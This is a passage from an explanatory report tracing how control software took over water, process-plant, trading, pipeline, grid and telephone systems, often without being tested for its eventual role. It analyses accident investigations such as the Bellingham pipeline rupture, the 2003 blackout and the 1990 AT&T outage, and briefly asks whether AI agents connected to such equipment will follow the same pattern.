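# How untested software came to control critical infrastructure, and whether AI agents will follow

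## Control software and the ways it can be untested

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems whose failure quickly harms many people: electric power, water, pipelines, communications and financial markets. Companies first used computers in these systems in the late 1950s. Programs now start pumps, open breakers and send orders to stock exchanges, mostly without a person approving each action. They gained this control one task at a time, and it seems that often nobody tested a program for the job it ended up doing. It is still unclear how accurate this description is, how much harm resulted, and whether the AI systems that companies now connect to the same equipment and markets are following the same pattern.

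### A tank and a trade

Suppose a water tank six metres deep supplies a small town. A sensor at the bottom measures the pressure of the water and puts out an electric current, 4 milliamps when the tank is empty and 20 when it is full. The current runs along a wire to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and switches pumps, valves or breakers. The program in the PLC turns the current back into a depth:

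depth = (current − 4) ÷ 16 × 6 metres

A current of 9 milliamps corresponds to a depth of 1.875 metres. The engineer who set up the PLC entered two set points, the values that trigger an action. The pump starts when the depth is below 2 metres and stops when it is above 5. Since 1.875 is less than 2, the PLC closes a switch, the pump starts and the water rises. The PLC reads the sensor again a fraction of a second later, and the cycle repeats until the depth passes 5 metres.

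Engineers call this closed-loop control. The pump changes the level, which changes the next reading, and the computer acts on that reading without a person carrying out each command. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), the US standards agency's handbook on computers that monitor or move physical equipment, describes two alternatives. In an open loop, the machine follows fixed settings whatever happens, like a pump on a timer. In manual mode, people control the process themselves. One reason the handbook gives for automating control is that some processes need faster or more regular responses than people can reliably manage.

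Operators watch the tank from the utility's control room through a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, the central software for monitoring and controlling distant equipment. It reads data from the PLC at intervals, every 5 or 60 seconds in NIST's worked example, displays the depth and raises an alarm when a value leaves its permitted range. Operators can also use it to change a set point or switch the pump off. But the PLC's control loop can run without them. If the SCADA server stops, the PLC continues with the last set points it received. If the sensor is wrong, operators see the same wrong depth that the PLC is acting on. Depending on the setup, NIST notes, the central software may issue commands automatically or leave them to the operator. A utility can therefore transfer control of a pump from a person to a program by changing a setting, without installing a new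 machine.

A stock trade follows a similar path. A customer asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares, and the request goes to an order router, software that splits it into smaller orders and sends them to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against a broker whose router had malfunctioned, calls the customer's request the "parent" order and the pieces its "children". The router might send an order for 400 shares to one exchange, 350 to another and 250 to a third, depending on how many each has on offer. The exchanges report what they have executed, the broker's software subtracts this from 1,000, and the router stops when nothing remains. This running count serves the same purpose as the level sensor, and a router without it can go on buying after the customer's order is full. The main difference is speed, which the SEC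 said can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". An operator may have an hour before a tank overflows, while a router can send a great many orders before anyone looks at a screen.

### What testing consists of

ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the syllabus of an international body that certifies software testers, divides testing into verification, which checks a program against its written requirements, and validation, which checks whether it meets its users' needs where they use it. If the requirements overstate the tank's depth as seven metres, code that follows them exactly will still flood the hillside, and only validation would reveal the error.

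Testers usually begin with single parts. For example, a programmer gives the depth formula a current of 9 milliamps and checks that it returns 1.875. Next they test parts together, with the real sensor wired to the real PLC. This can reveal that the new model of sensor puts out 0 to 20 milliamps instead of 4 to 20, which makes the depth wrong even though each part works. They then test the whole system, and its links to other systems, in an environment that ISTQB says should be as similar as possible to the real one. Ideally, the utility's own operators, who will use the system, run the last tests, filling and draining the tank for a week to see whether they would trust it.

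FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, offers trading firms similar guidance in *Regulatory Notice 15-09*. It suggests that people independent of the developers test a trading algorithm on machines separate from the live ones, under conditions that include fast and adverse markets. The firm should then release the algorithm in a small pilot and expand it only as results confirm that it works. FINRA drew most of these recommendations from problems its staff had found in investigations.

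Whenever a program changes, it has to be tested again. Testers first confirm that the repair fixed the fault, then repeat older tests to see whether it broke anything else. The syllabus calls these repeats regression tests and warns that the damage may turn up in other parts of the system or in other systems connected to it. In an office this is routine, and software can do much of it overnight, but it is much harder at a pumping station. NIST wants both the vendor and the user to test updates thoroughly before installation, but it also describes processes that run continuously, outages that operators must plan days or weeks ahead, and equipment that stays in service for 10 to 15 years or longer. It advises trying security patches first on a test system under field conditions, "if possible", but a town with one tank rarely has a second one for testing.

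Fuzz testing covers some of the remaining input, the kind that no working sensor or well-meaning customer would send. *Intro Fuzz Testing*, a University of Wisconsin chapter, describes the simplest form, in which a tester feeds random input to a program and watches whether it crashes or hangs. The method started as a class project and was first published in 1990. According to *Fuzzing*, a glossary entry from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, testers can try far more inputs this way than with ordinary tests because nobody has to work out the correct answers beforehand, but they miss many wrong answers that don't make the program crash or hang.

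If a digger cuts the tank's sensor cable, the current falls to zero and the formula gives a depth of −1.5 metres. The PLC compares −1.5 with 2, starts the pump and leaves it running. Because the PLC doesn't crash, a fuzz test would expose the error only if the programmer had already added a check that the depth is between 0 and 6 metres, and a programmer who thought of that check would probably have dealt with the broken cable too.

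ISTQB teaches that testing can show that defects are present but cannot prove that there are none, and that testing everything is impossible except in trivial cases. So "tested" is never a complete description of a program. It also matters which version the testers ran, for what job, in what environment and alongside what other systems.

### Four ways of being untested

An *untested change* is new or altered code that someone puts into service without testing it. For example, an engineer might shorten a pump's starting delay and load the new program straight into the live PLC. This is what people usually mean by untested software, and it is the easiest kind to prevent because the risk arises at a visible moment, when someone installs the code.

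There may be no such moment with an *untested role*, where people test software for one job and then give it another job or more authority. Suppose a utility buys a program that forecasts tomorrow's demand for water, checks its forecasts for a year, and then lets it change the pump's set points. The forecasting code can stay exactly the same, so a procedure that calls for new tests whenever the code changes would not catch this. The year of good forecasts would even count in the program's favour, although an error of a tenth that was only a nuisance in a forecast could empty a tank once the program controls the pump.

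Software is in an *untested environment* when it runs under different conditions from those it was tested in. For example, a manufacturer tests a PLC on a closed network, and ten years later the utility connects it to the internet so that staff can check the tank from home. The syllabus lists a move to a new operating environment as one reason to test again. For industrial equipment, this move was gradual and widespread. According to NIST, early control systems were isolated and ran proprietary protocols on specialised hardware, and cheap standard networking has been replacing those protocols since. One result is that anyone on the public internet can reach some control devices.

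The last is an *untested interaction*, between programs that each work alone but have never been tested together. For example, one program keeps the tank level above 2 metres, another cuts the pumps when electricity is expensive, and on a hot evening the two switch the pump motor on and off until it burns out. Different companies may own the two programs, and it is then unclear who should have tested them together. The problem can also arise within a single firm, and FINRA advises compliance staff to monitor for activity caused by several algorithms interacting.

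Some real cases will fit more than one of these categories. Connecting an old PLC to the internet usually also means installing new software, so a failure could count as an untested change or an untested environment. The practical way to sort a case is to ask which missing test would have caught the failure.

### Limits, fallbacks and AI agents

Because testing always leaves something out, engineers also build protection that works even if the program is wrong. An independent limit is a cap or stop enforced outside the program it restrains. On the tank, it could be a float switch just under the rim, wired into the pump's power supply. When the water lifts the float, the circuit opens and the pump stops, whatever depth the PLC has calculated. Chemical plants and refineries have elaborate versions, which NIST calls safety instrumented systems, with their own sensors, logic and valves. Designers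 traditionally kept these physically separate from the ordinary controls. Some newer products combine the two, occasionally in one device from one vendor. This lets the safety system pass information to the control system, but gives up some of the separation that made the limit independent.

Unlike the control program, a limit of this kind can be tested almost completely. A float switch has two positions, and a technician can lift it by hand.

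In US stock trading, the SEC's Market Access Rule, published in the Federal Register as *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), requires brokers to block erroneous orders, and orders above preset credit and capital thresholds, before they enter the market. With limited exceptions, these checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so the customer whose software sends the orders cannot control them. This requirement offers less protection when the faulty software is the broker's own. In that case, the check has to sit between the router and the exchange and stop orders automatically. The SEC's 2013 order describes a weaker arrangement, in which an account's position limit was not linked to any automatic stop, so a person had to notice the problem. Brokers can also get the checks themselves wrong. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, which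 summarizes the rule and common failings under it, describes firms that left certain types of order out of their price checks and firms that relied on a vendor's controls without understanding how they worked.

Stopping is also not always safe. Halting the pump when the tank is full prevents a flood, but if the pump stays off, the town runs out of water. Shutting down a power station creates a similar problem. Operators therefore need a manual fallback, a way to run the process by hand when the software fails. For the tank, this takes a switch at the pump, a gauge that doesn't depend on the PLC, and staff who have done it before. Markets have less to fall back on. A firm can shut down a malfunctioning algorithm, and FINRA suggests making that possible in very few steps, but clerks with telephones could not take over the order flow of a large modern broker.

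AI agents are the newest candidates for a place in these loops. An agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) connected to tools, so that it can take actions as well as write text. At the water utility, an agent might go through the night's alarms and then adjust a set point through the SCADA software. At a broker, it might turn a customer's typed sentence into orders. The four categories apply to agents as they do to any program, the untested role perhaps most of all, since a utility that has tried out a model for writing shift reports can give it control of the pumps by granting it one more tool. Ordinary tests are awkward to write for an agent because they need a known input and a correct output, and an agent's input can be almost any sentence or file. The float switch cuts the power whether the command came from a person, a formula or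 a language model.

### What would count against the claim

This report examines the claim that companies handed infrastructure over to software in small steps, often without testing it for the job it ended up doing, and that skipping those tests led to serious failures. If the claim is true, it gives some reason to expect the same to happen with AI agents.

Failures of well-tested software would count against the claim that missing tests explain failures in control software. A few such cases would not settle much, since testing cannot prove the absence of defects and some tested programs are bound to fail. But if thoroughly tested systems failed about as often and as badly as neglected ones, missing tests would be a poor explanation. After any accident, someone can name a condition the testers left out and call it an untested environment, and a claim that can explain every failure this way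 is worth very little. A fairer rule is to call software untested only if someone could have named the missing test beforehand and could feasibly have run it. Otherwise, the failure should count against the claim.

Untested software that did no harm would also count against the claim, but it is much harder to find. Some defects never cause a failure, as ISTQB points out, and nobody investigates a pump that works. Accident reports can therefore show how a skipped test led to damage, but not how often skipping one is harmless. There may be thousands of controllers that were never properly tested and have filled their tanks without incident for twenty years. In some of those tanks, a float switch rather than the software will have prevented an overflow.

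## How computers gained control step by step

Automatic control is older than the computer. *Taking a Look Back at Control*, Pitt's history of control in the process industries, dates the general use of pneumatic controllers in oil, gas and chemical plants to the 1940s. Like the PLC for the water tank, each controller held one temperature, flow or level at its set point, but it did so with air pressure. People in the control room chose the set points. The first process computers took over that task, and computers later took over the valves from the pneumatic controllers and their electronic successors.

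### Advice, set points, valves

In the most cautious arrangement, the computer only gave advice. Pitt mentions early machines, mostly analog, that did complex calculations for engineers, who then decided what to adjust. *How To Plan Computer Control* (Phister, 1959) set out a plan for going all the way to closed-loop control, which many large companies were reportedly already using. Phister was director of engineering at Thompson-Ramo-Wooldridge, which sold process computers.

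The firm's own RW-300 followed within months. One began running a unit that turned propylene into gasoline at Texaco's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, on 12 March 1959 according to Pitt, or 4 April according to *Hydrocarbon Processing* (2022). It adjusted 19 settings every hour. Pitt reports that conversion rose from 80% to 91% and that the $98,000 computer paid for itself in under three years. *Measurement and Control Basics*, a textbook, traces the design to a computer that lost an Air Force competition. The winning system, from a rival, flew an aircraft by changing the set points of its autopilot, and the RW-300 controlled the refinery in much the same way. *Hydrocarbon Processing* calls Port Arthur direct digital control, but Pitt describes the machine as adjusting independent controllers, which engineers call supervisory control. A plant under supervisory control kept working with the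 computer switched off.

In January 1960 another RW-300 began running a whole Monsanto ammonia plant, at Luling, Louisiana. Laspe explained in *On Stream Computers* (1963) that the plant suited a computer because its output depended on how hard the compressors could work, which changed with the weather. Operators made the large corrections at most several times a shift, while the computer adjusted the flow every eight minutes. Laspe worked for the manufacturer and gave no profit figures, which were confidential, so the claim of success is hard to check. The project's requirements do show some care, though, because the system had to detect faults in the instruments or in the computer itself and keep them from affecting the process.

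In 1962, the British company ICI went a step further at its soda ash works in Fleetwood, Lancashire. A Ferranti Argus 200, identical to a computer used for the Bloodhound 2 missile, took in 209 measurements and operated 90 control valves. The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry *Argus 200 process control computer* describes the installation as "said to be" the first direct digital control system for an industrial process.

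In direct digital control the computer calculates the valve movement itself. Smith (1970), in *Digital Control of Industrial Processes*, gave the standard formula. Without a third term that most conventional controllers also left out, it is:

change in valve = K × (error now − previous error) + K × (T ÷ Tᵢ) × error now

The error is the set point minus the measurement, T is the time between readings, and K and Tᵢ are constants that engineers tune largely by trial and error. For example, if a flow should be 100 litres a minute but was 97 at the previous reading and is 96 now, the error has grown from 3 to 4. With K = 0.5, a reading every second and Tᵢ = 10 seconds, the formula gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.7, so the computer opens the valve by 0.7% of its travel and then repeats the calculation for the next valve.

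Sharing one computer among all the valves was supposed to save money, but it meant that one fault could stop everything. Kloch and Schoeffler (1964), in *Direct digital control at the threshold*, pointed out that a broken analog controller (the older pneumatic or electronic kind) puts one loop out of action, while a broken computer can shut down the process. Potential customers wanted the computer to be available 99.95% of the time, which allows about four hours of downtime a year, and existing machines fell short by roughly a factor of ten. Plants therefore kept a backup. Smith wrote that this was often a complete analog system, which cancelled the savings on hardware.

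| Arrangement | Who or what chooses the set point | What moves the valve | If the computer stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Operator | Analog controller | Operator works without advice |
| Supervisory control | Computer | Analog controller | Last set points stay in force |
| Direct digital control | Operator or another computer | Computer | Valves normally freeze until a backup or a person takes over |

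In these first years, engineers did test control software for the kind of job it ended up doing. Several companies simulated direct digital control before anyone relied on it, and Kloch and Schoeffler describe a trial in which Monsanto and a partner let an RW-300 run ten loops on a distillation column in Texas City. All ten responded at least as well as they had under analog control. The savings estimate from the trial, however, was for a system of 200 loops. Westinghouse, which was about to put every boiler loop of a Chicago power-station unit under computer control, based the program on a detailed computer study of the boilers.

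Plants did not always move toward more computer control. *We've Heard of ROLMs; But What the Heck is a Dual-ROLM?* (2011), a memoir that covers computing at a paper mill, describes controller knobs turning by themselves as an IBM 1800 changed the set points. But operators often ran the processes by hand anyway, and the computer did little more than collect data. Smith also thought that most installations in 1970 were supervisory, with direct control of a few loops where that was worthwhile.

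Smaller machines then spread direct control more widely. A purpose-built SCADA computer for pipelines appeared in 1965. In 1968, General Motors asked for a replacement for the cabinets of relays that ran its production lines. This led to the PLC, which process plants later adopted. From 1975, manufacturers sold systems that divided a plant's control among many linked controllers. Pitt dates the arrival of AI in process control to the 1980s, citing an expert system (a program built from specialists' rules) that handled 20,000 signals and alarms at a Texaco refinery.

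Published accounts show the order of the steps and the reasons people gave for them, but they don't provide a failure rate. Laspe cites a trade survey that counted 159 sales of control computers by May 1962, and Pitt puts the number in the United States at 400 by 1965. Few of these computers have a published history. Vendors and engineers wrote up the first installations and the successful ones, and Smith mentions "a few outright failures" without naming any.

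### Control networks and Modbus

Early control networks ran proprietary protocols over private wires or leased lines. As late as the 1990s, Pitt writes, manufacturers were fighting over some 20 rival industrial standards. Ethernet was by then common in offices, and factory operators liked using the same equipment in both places. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says control systems moved to Windows, Unix-like systems and the internet's protocols to reduce costs and improve performance. Connecting the plant to the office network let managers see live data and let engineers work on the process from more places. Companies also left dial-up modems open so that somebody could diagnose faults remotely.

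Modicon, the company that grew out of the first PLC, published the Modbus protocol in 1979 so that its controllers could exchange data over a cable. A message that changes a setting contains the device number, a code for the action, the setting's address in the PLC's memory, the new value, and a checksum that catches transmission errors. It has no field for a password or the sender's identity. Suppose the town's PLC controls a pump that fills a six-metre tank, and register 40 holds the level at which the pump stops, 500 centimetres. In the message "17, 6, 40, 900", 17 is the device, 6 is the code for writing one register, 40 is the register, and 900 is the new value. The PLC checks that the message is well formed and stores the number. The pump will now run until the water is nine metres deep, so the tank will overflow.

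That was reasonable in 1979, because the cable usually ran inside a plant and anyone who could reach it could probably also reach the pump. Modbus TCP, the 1999 internet version, put the same action codes and values inside internet packets. It dropped the checksum, because the protocol underneath has its own, and added no check on who was sending. A version with encryption and certificates followed in 2018, but it works only where the equipment at both ends supports it, and control equipment stays in use for a long time. GAO put the typical life of a control system at about 20 years and in 2004 found devices still using a processor from the late 1970s.

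Modbus over the internet is, in one sense, an example of software used in an environment it was never tested for. Nobody in 1979 could have been expected to test whether a device would obey a stranger's command sent over the internet. By 1999 engineers could easily have run that test with two computers and a spare PLC, but it would have told them little, since anyone who read the specification could see that the command would work. Internet scans have since found many such devices connected anyway. The utilities that connected them needed to decide who should be able to reach them, and more testing would not have settled that.

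### Trading

In the plants, computers took over a decision first and the machinery afterwards. The order was roughly reversed in stock markets, where computers started by carrying messages between people and took over decisions last.

Nasdaq opened in 1971 as a network of screens that showed dealers' prices, but brokers still traded by telephone. In 1976 the New York Stock Exchange introduced its Designated Order Turnaround system, which sent small orders electronically from brokers' offices to the trading floor, where a specialist (the person in charge of trading in that stock) executed them. Toronto's exchange went further in 1977 with a computer that matched buyers and sellers itself. Nasdaq added automatic execution of small orders in the mid-1980s. During the crash of October 1987 many of its dealers failed to answer their telephones, and afterwards Nasdaq required dealers to take part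 in the automatic system.

In the 1990s, electronic markets such as Island matched orders without a trading floor or a specialist. US exchanges switched from pricing stocks in fractions of a dollar to pricing them in cents in 2001. In 2005 the SEC adopted rules that protected a quote from being bypassed only if a computer could execute against it immediately. By then, brokers were selling algorithms that decided when and where to send each piece of a large order. Other firms ran programs that also chose what to buy and sell.

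The stages from the chemical plant apply fairly well to trading. A trader who gives an algorithm a quantity and a deadline is like an operator who chooses a set point and lets the program control the valve. When a firm's program also picks the trades, the program is choosing the set point too. This chronology doesn't show how much testing came before each step, and most of the code must have worked on most days, since firms kept using it. But the SEC did not require brokers to check orders automatically before they reached the market until 2010, when all of these steps were already complete.

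### The warnings of 1997 and 2004

Official warnings about control systems came early. In October 1997, the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection, a body of government and industry representatives, delivered *Critical Foundations* to President Clinton. The commission saw no sign of an imminent attack, but it found that the growing use of SCADA in energy gave "increasing ability to cause serious damage and disruption by cyber means". It attributed this to off-the-shelf hardware and software, connections to other company networks, and modems whose protection an intruder could bypass. Companies were linking their control and business systems to cut costs and raise efficiency. The commission reported that many industry officials knew connecting to the internet brought serious vulnerabilities, but that most companies were connecting anyway.

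Both this warning and GAO's later one were about hostile intruders, so they bear on untested software only indirectly, but they show when utilities could no longer say that nobody had thought of the new environment. The 1997 report came closer to the subject when it discussed the "Year 2000" fault, which made programs misread dates after 1999. It said that to fix the fault, companies would have to let many people change operational programs and "place them in service with less than adequate testing". The commission worried that an adversary who got access to the programs this way could learn enough about a company to design an attack on it. The passage clearly predicted inadequately tested changes, yet January 2000 passed without a major infrastructure failure in the United States. Either the companies tested more than the commission expected or a good deal of poorly tested code turned out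 to work. Both possibilities count somewhat against the claim that skipped tests lead to serious failures.

The government's first response was mostly organisational. The Department of Commerce (1997) invited public comment in November, and in May 1998 a presidential directive assigned a federal agency to each sector and encouraged companies to share information about threats. The commission had also asked the Department of Energy to fund a pilot test bed for protecting energy infrastructure. In March 2004, GAO reported that a national SCADA test bed was still being planned and that a lack of money had delayed its first phases.

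GAO repeated much of the 1997 diagnosis and added that the parts of control systems "increasingly make vital decisions that were once made by humans", which would make an attack more damaging. It also asked why so little had changed. Part of the answer was technical, since many controllers had too little processing power for encryption, and owners often needed the vendor's approval before they could install a security patch. The rest was money. Several vendors told GAO that industry saw little threat because no cyberattack had been reported to have seriously disrupted a US control system. But there was no formal process for collecting such reports, so the lack of them was weak evidence of safety. (It was weak evidence of danger too.)

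By then the Department of Energy had published 21 steps for securing SCADA networks, the new Department of Homeland Security had set up a control systems section, and the electricity industry's reliability council was preparing to draft a standard. GAO recommended only that Homeland Security develop a strategy for coordinating these efforts, and the department agreed. Three and a half years later, GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2007) was subtitled "Multiple Efforts to Secure Control Systems Are Under Way, but Challenges Remain". Federal regulators approved mandatory cybersecurity standards for the high-voltage power grid in January 2008, more than ten years after the first warning. In the meantime, companies had kept connecting equipment that would stay in service for another twenty years.

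### Losing the way back to manual control

Each of these steps made it harder to go back to running the process by hand, but dependence on automatic controls began before computers. Pitt describes a refinery that an American company designed in 1951 for an Asian country. The country's officials asked the company to leave out most of the automatic controls so that thousands of people could have jobs watching gauges and turning valves, and they were willing to accept poorer performance. The designers studied the idea and replied that it was impossible.

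Operators of the early computerised plants could return to the previous stage of control. They could switch off a supervisory computer and choose the set points themselves, and where a computer drove the valves, there was often an analog system as a backup. Either fallback needed people able to run it as well as equipment. Pitt notes that cheap microprocessors later made redundant controllers affordable. A second computer protects the plant if the first one breaks, but if both run the same program, an error in it will affect both, and operators get no practice in running the plant without a computer.

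The President's Commission thought in 1997 that downsizing had also deprived the energy industries of expertise that would be difficult to replace, and that leaner operations had less reserve capacity. According to GAO, many remote stations had no staff, so someone would have to drive to each pump or valve to work it by hand. The SEC said that contingency arrangements could restore trading on the New York Stock Exchange within several days if it lost both its data-processing and its operations centre, but noted that nobody had ever tested them.

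There are few good figures on how much of this ability remains. In a 2023 survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, 56% of industrial organisations had documented and practised a plan for running in a reduced or manual mode during a cyber incident. But a plan that works for one shift may not work for a week, and a single year's figure cannot show whether the ability has declined.

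Even a week may be too short a horizon. The SANS Institute (2025) reported from a later survey of more than 330 industrial cybersecurity professionals that almost one in five incidents took over a month to resolve fully. Some of that month is presumably spent cleaning up after the plant is running again, and only 40% of incidents in SANS Institute's *2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* (2025) disrupted operations. The respondents were also security staff, and the operators who would have to work the pumps by hand might give a different estimate of how long they could do so.

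## Accident investigations in pipelines, power and networks

Accident reports contain the most detailed evidence of how control software fails in service. Investigators can read the computer's logs, examine the equipment and question the staff, so they can often establish what each program did, to the minute, and what its owner had tested beforehand. In some cases it is obvious which test was missing, but in others the owner had tested a good deal, or the software did exactly what its designers wanted.

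### The Bellingham pipeline

Olympic Pipe Line Company carried gasoline and other fuels through about 400 miles of pipe in Washington State. Controllers near Seattle used a SCADA system to read pressures, start pumps and move valves at distant stations, some of them unstaffed. The system ran on one computer, with an identical one as a backup.

Shortly before 3 p.m. on 10 June 1999, an employee began adding records for pump vibration readings to the SCADA system's historical database. He was a pipeline controller temporarily assigned as computer administrator and had no formal training in the SCADA software. He worked on the computer that was running the pipeline, and the backup computer copied his entries automatically. Error messages about the database appeared at about 3:10 p.m., according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham,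 Washington, June 10, 1999* (2002). He checked the new records, found nothing wrong and left the control centre.

Meanwhile, a controller was switching the flow of gasoline from one terminal to another. This normally raised the pressure in the pipe, and controllers usually responded by starting a second pump at Woodinville, further down the line. At 3:18:58 the computer failed to carry out that command. Within a few minutes, the interval between its sensor readings grew from 3 seconds to more than 400. The controller telephoned an electrician at another station, who shut down a pump there, but the rising pressure was setting off automatic protections along the line. One of them closed a valve at the Bayview terminal, and the pressure behind the valve jumped from 215 to 1,494 pounds per square inch (psi) in about a minute. At about 3:28 the pipe broke in Bellingham, some 23 miles upstream.

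Nobody in the control centre realised this. The supervisor deleted the new records, the computers recovered, and at 4:11 the controller began to restart the line with the supervisor's approval. The pressure trend at Bayview would have pointed to a break, but six months after the terminal opened, Olympic still had no ready-made screen to display it. The restart caused about a third of the 237,000-gallon spill. The gasoline ran into a creek and caught fire shortly after 5 p.m. Two ten-year-old boys and an 18-year-old man died.

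Olympic had not tested the new records on a separate computer first. The NTSB concluded that the database work had probably caused the slowdown, and that off-line testing might have exposed the error. Engineers later tried to reproduce the failure, but they no longer had the original records, which had been deleted to fix the problem. They repeatedly fed faulty records into the database without causing the failure again, so a test on a separate computer might not have revealed it either.

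The database work was also only the last of five probable causes on the board's list. A contractor had gouged the pipe in 1994, and Olympic misjudged inspection results that should have led it to dig up the damaged section. A model put the pressure at the break at 1,433 psi, less than the 1,602 psi that regulations allowed there during a brief surge, and the board thought an undamaged pipe would probably have held. The valve at Bayview had also closed unexpectedly 41 times since December. Olympic did not treat this as abnormal, since the valve was working as designed, and never properly investigated it. (The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this kind of habituation the normalisation of deviance.)

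Bayview did have an independent limit, a relief valve meant to open when the pressure rose too high. The manufacturer had supplied it with a spring for low pressures, and an Olympic mechanic set it to a pressure that squeezed the spring flat. The mechanic then used a hydraulic pump to test the pilot, the small device that triggers the valve, and reported that it worked. When investigators tested the complete valve after the accident, it stayed shut at almost 800 psi, although it was set to open at 650. Olympic maintained that its method met the federal requirement for a test close to real operating conditions, although the mechanic had tested only part of the valve.

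### The silent alarms of August 2003

FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, monitored its high-voltage lines with software made by GE. The software's alarm program, IT World Canada explains, gave operators visual and audible signals of events on their part of the grid. On the afternoon of 14 August 2003 the program stopped working. The operators got no warning that it had, so they kept treating the absence of alarms as a sign that all was well.

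The fault was a race condition, an error that appears only when two programs happen to act in a particular order. A coding mistake let two programs write to the same data at the same time. For a simplified example of how this can stop an alarm program, suppose a queue stores each alarm in a numbered slot, each slot holds the number of the next one, and the queue ends at slot 7.

1. Program A looks for a free slot and finds slot 8.
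2. Before A has marked slot 8 as taken, program B looks for a free slot and finds slot 8 as well.
3. A adds its alarm by writing "next: 8" in slot 7. The queue now ends at slot 8.
4. B adds its alarm by writing "next: 8" in the last slot, which is now slot 8 itself.

The alarm program reads slot 7, moves to slot 8, finds slot 8 listed as the next slot, and keeps rereading it. Because the program hasn't crashed, nothing restarts it, and new alarms pile up unread. If A had finished a few milliseconds earlier, B would have found slot 9 and the fault would have gone unnoticed. FirstEnergy's alarm program fell into an endless loop of this general kind.

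The last alarm at FirstEnergy sounded at 2:14 p.m. The alarm program was stuck, and its backlog overloaded the main server, which failed at 2:41. The backup server took over the same stuck program and failed 13 minutes later. At 3:05 the first of three major lines sagged into a tree. Technicians restarted the main server at 3:08, but the alarms still didn't work, and the technicians did not ask the operators about them. The other two lines had failed by 3:42. People at neighbouring organisations telephoned with warnings, but FirstEnergy's operators discounted them at first because they had seen no alarm. Shortly after 4 p.m. another line overloaded, and the failure then spread faster than anyone could respond. Up to 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power, according to *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004). NS Energy's *USA . BLACKOUTS* puts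 the damage at $4 billion to $10 billion.

Investigators differed on how much they blamed the software. In its interim report, the joint American and Canadian task force thought the software failure "may have contributed significantly". In the final report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) said the blackout could have been prevented and advised the two governments first of all to make the industry's reliability rules compulsory. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), the final report put most of the blame on FirstEnergy's poor communications, inadequate training and untrimmed trees. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, which writes reliability rules for the North American grid, refused to list the alarm failure as a cause. It held that causes were things people and organisations did or failed to do, and that "the alarm processor failed"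 was only an event. That is a reasonable policy for a body that makes rules for organisations, but inadequate testing could still count as a cause under it, because organisations decide what to test.

GE had tested the alarm program, and utilities had run it for a reported three million hours without encountering the fault. The error was in four million lines of code, and engineers took weeks to find it even though they knew it was there. It seems unlikely that anyone could have specified the right test beforehand, so this error counts against the claim that skipped tests explain the failures.

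Stopping the alarm program on purpose during a quiet shift, to see whether the operators noticed, would have been a much simpler test and might still have prevented most of the trouble. FirstEnergy had no reliable way to tell operators that the alarms had stopped working, and a drill would have revealed this regardless of why they had stopped. I would therefore class the blackout as a case of untested interaction between the alarm program, the backup server and the people who depended on both.

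### The telephone outages of 1990 and 1991

In 1990, AT&T's long-distance network ran on 114 large computers called switches, which routed calls and sent one another messages when they were out of service. The company had loaded new software into all of them in December 1989, partly to process some of these messages faster. On the afternoon of 15 January, equipment connected to the New York switch developed a fault. Telephone World's *The Crash of the AT&T Network in 1990* reprints an explanation by Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development. He said the New York switch stopped taking calls for a few seconds while it ran its recovery code, then resumed sending calls to the others.

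The other switches treated the first message from the New York switch as a sign that it was working again, and updated their records. If a second message arrived during the update, within about a hundredth of a second, the program reached a misplaced "break" statement. The programmer had put it inside an "if" clause, apparently expecting it to end only that clause. But in C, "break" leaves the whole surrounding block, so the program skipped the lines that prepared the second message for processing, then processed it anyway and overwrote some of its own data.

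A switch that detected this damage reset itself. When it came back, it released its backlog of calls, which arrived close enough together to trigger the same error in neighbouring switches. *All Circuits are Busy Now* reports that this cycle blocked over 50 million calls in the nine hours before the network stabilised. AT&T estimated that about half of the long-distance, international and toll-free calls dialled on its network had failed (Sims, 1990, *Computer Failure Disrupts A.T.&T. Long Distance*).

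*All Circuits are Busy Now* also describes the upgraded code as "rigorously tested". *TCAT Application to AT&T Phone System Crash*, an application note for a tool that measures how much of a program its tests have run, disputes this. It argues that the testers had clearly never run the branch with the misplaced statement, and would very likely have found the mistake if they had. The note was promoting a product, but I think the argument is sound. Running every branch at least once was an established technique in 1989, so someone could have specified this test. A tester might still have dismissed the result, because one switch that resets itself and recovers in seconds looks like a small problem. It became a nine-hour outage only in a network of switches running the same code. The outage therefore seems to have come partly from an untested change and partly from an untested interaction between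 switches.

Local telephone networks failed in several American cities in June and July 1991. The networks had recently adopted separate signalling computers, which tell the rest of the network how to route each call. The computers that failed came from DSC Communications in Texas. Deseret News' *Typo disrupted phone service to 12 million last summer* (1991) lists a three-hour outage for 3 million customers around Los Angeles and a six-hour outage for 1 million in Pittsburgh, who lost service again the next day. A four-minute outage in San Francisco affected 2.4 million customers.

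DSC normally tested its software for four months before sending it out. A company representative told Congress that DSC had skipped this testing for a change requested by one customer, "because the change was small", and had distributed the result to five of the seven regional telephone companies. The testimony appears in teaching material on computing ethics from NSTA, an American science teachers' association. The flaw was three wrong binary digits. Deseret News calls it a typo, which is consistent with this because a single mistyped character can change several digits. In both accounts a small change caused the outages, but the timing differs. DSC said it distributed the change between December and April, while the newspaper described a patch to an update that DSC had field-tested in June.

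This is the clearest untested change among the cases here, because DSC had a suitable test and chose not to run it. The possible damage depended on what the code controlled and how many networks used it, so the number of altered digits was a poor guide to the risk. Phone companies also did not share warnings well. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Outages Linked to Phone Firms' Failure to Share Information*, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found that key staff at Bell Atlantic, which served Pittsburgh, apparently did not know about a failure at Pacific Bell on 10 June.

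### Solar inverters and data centres

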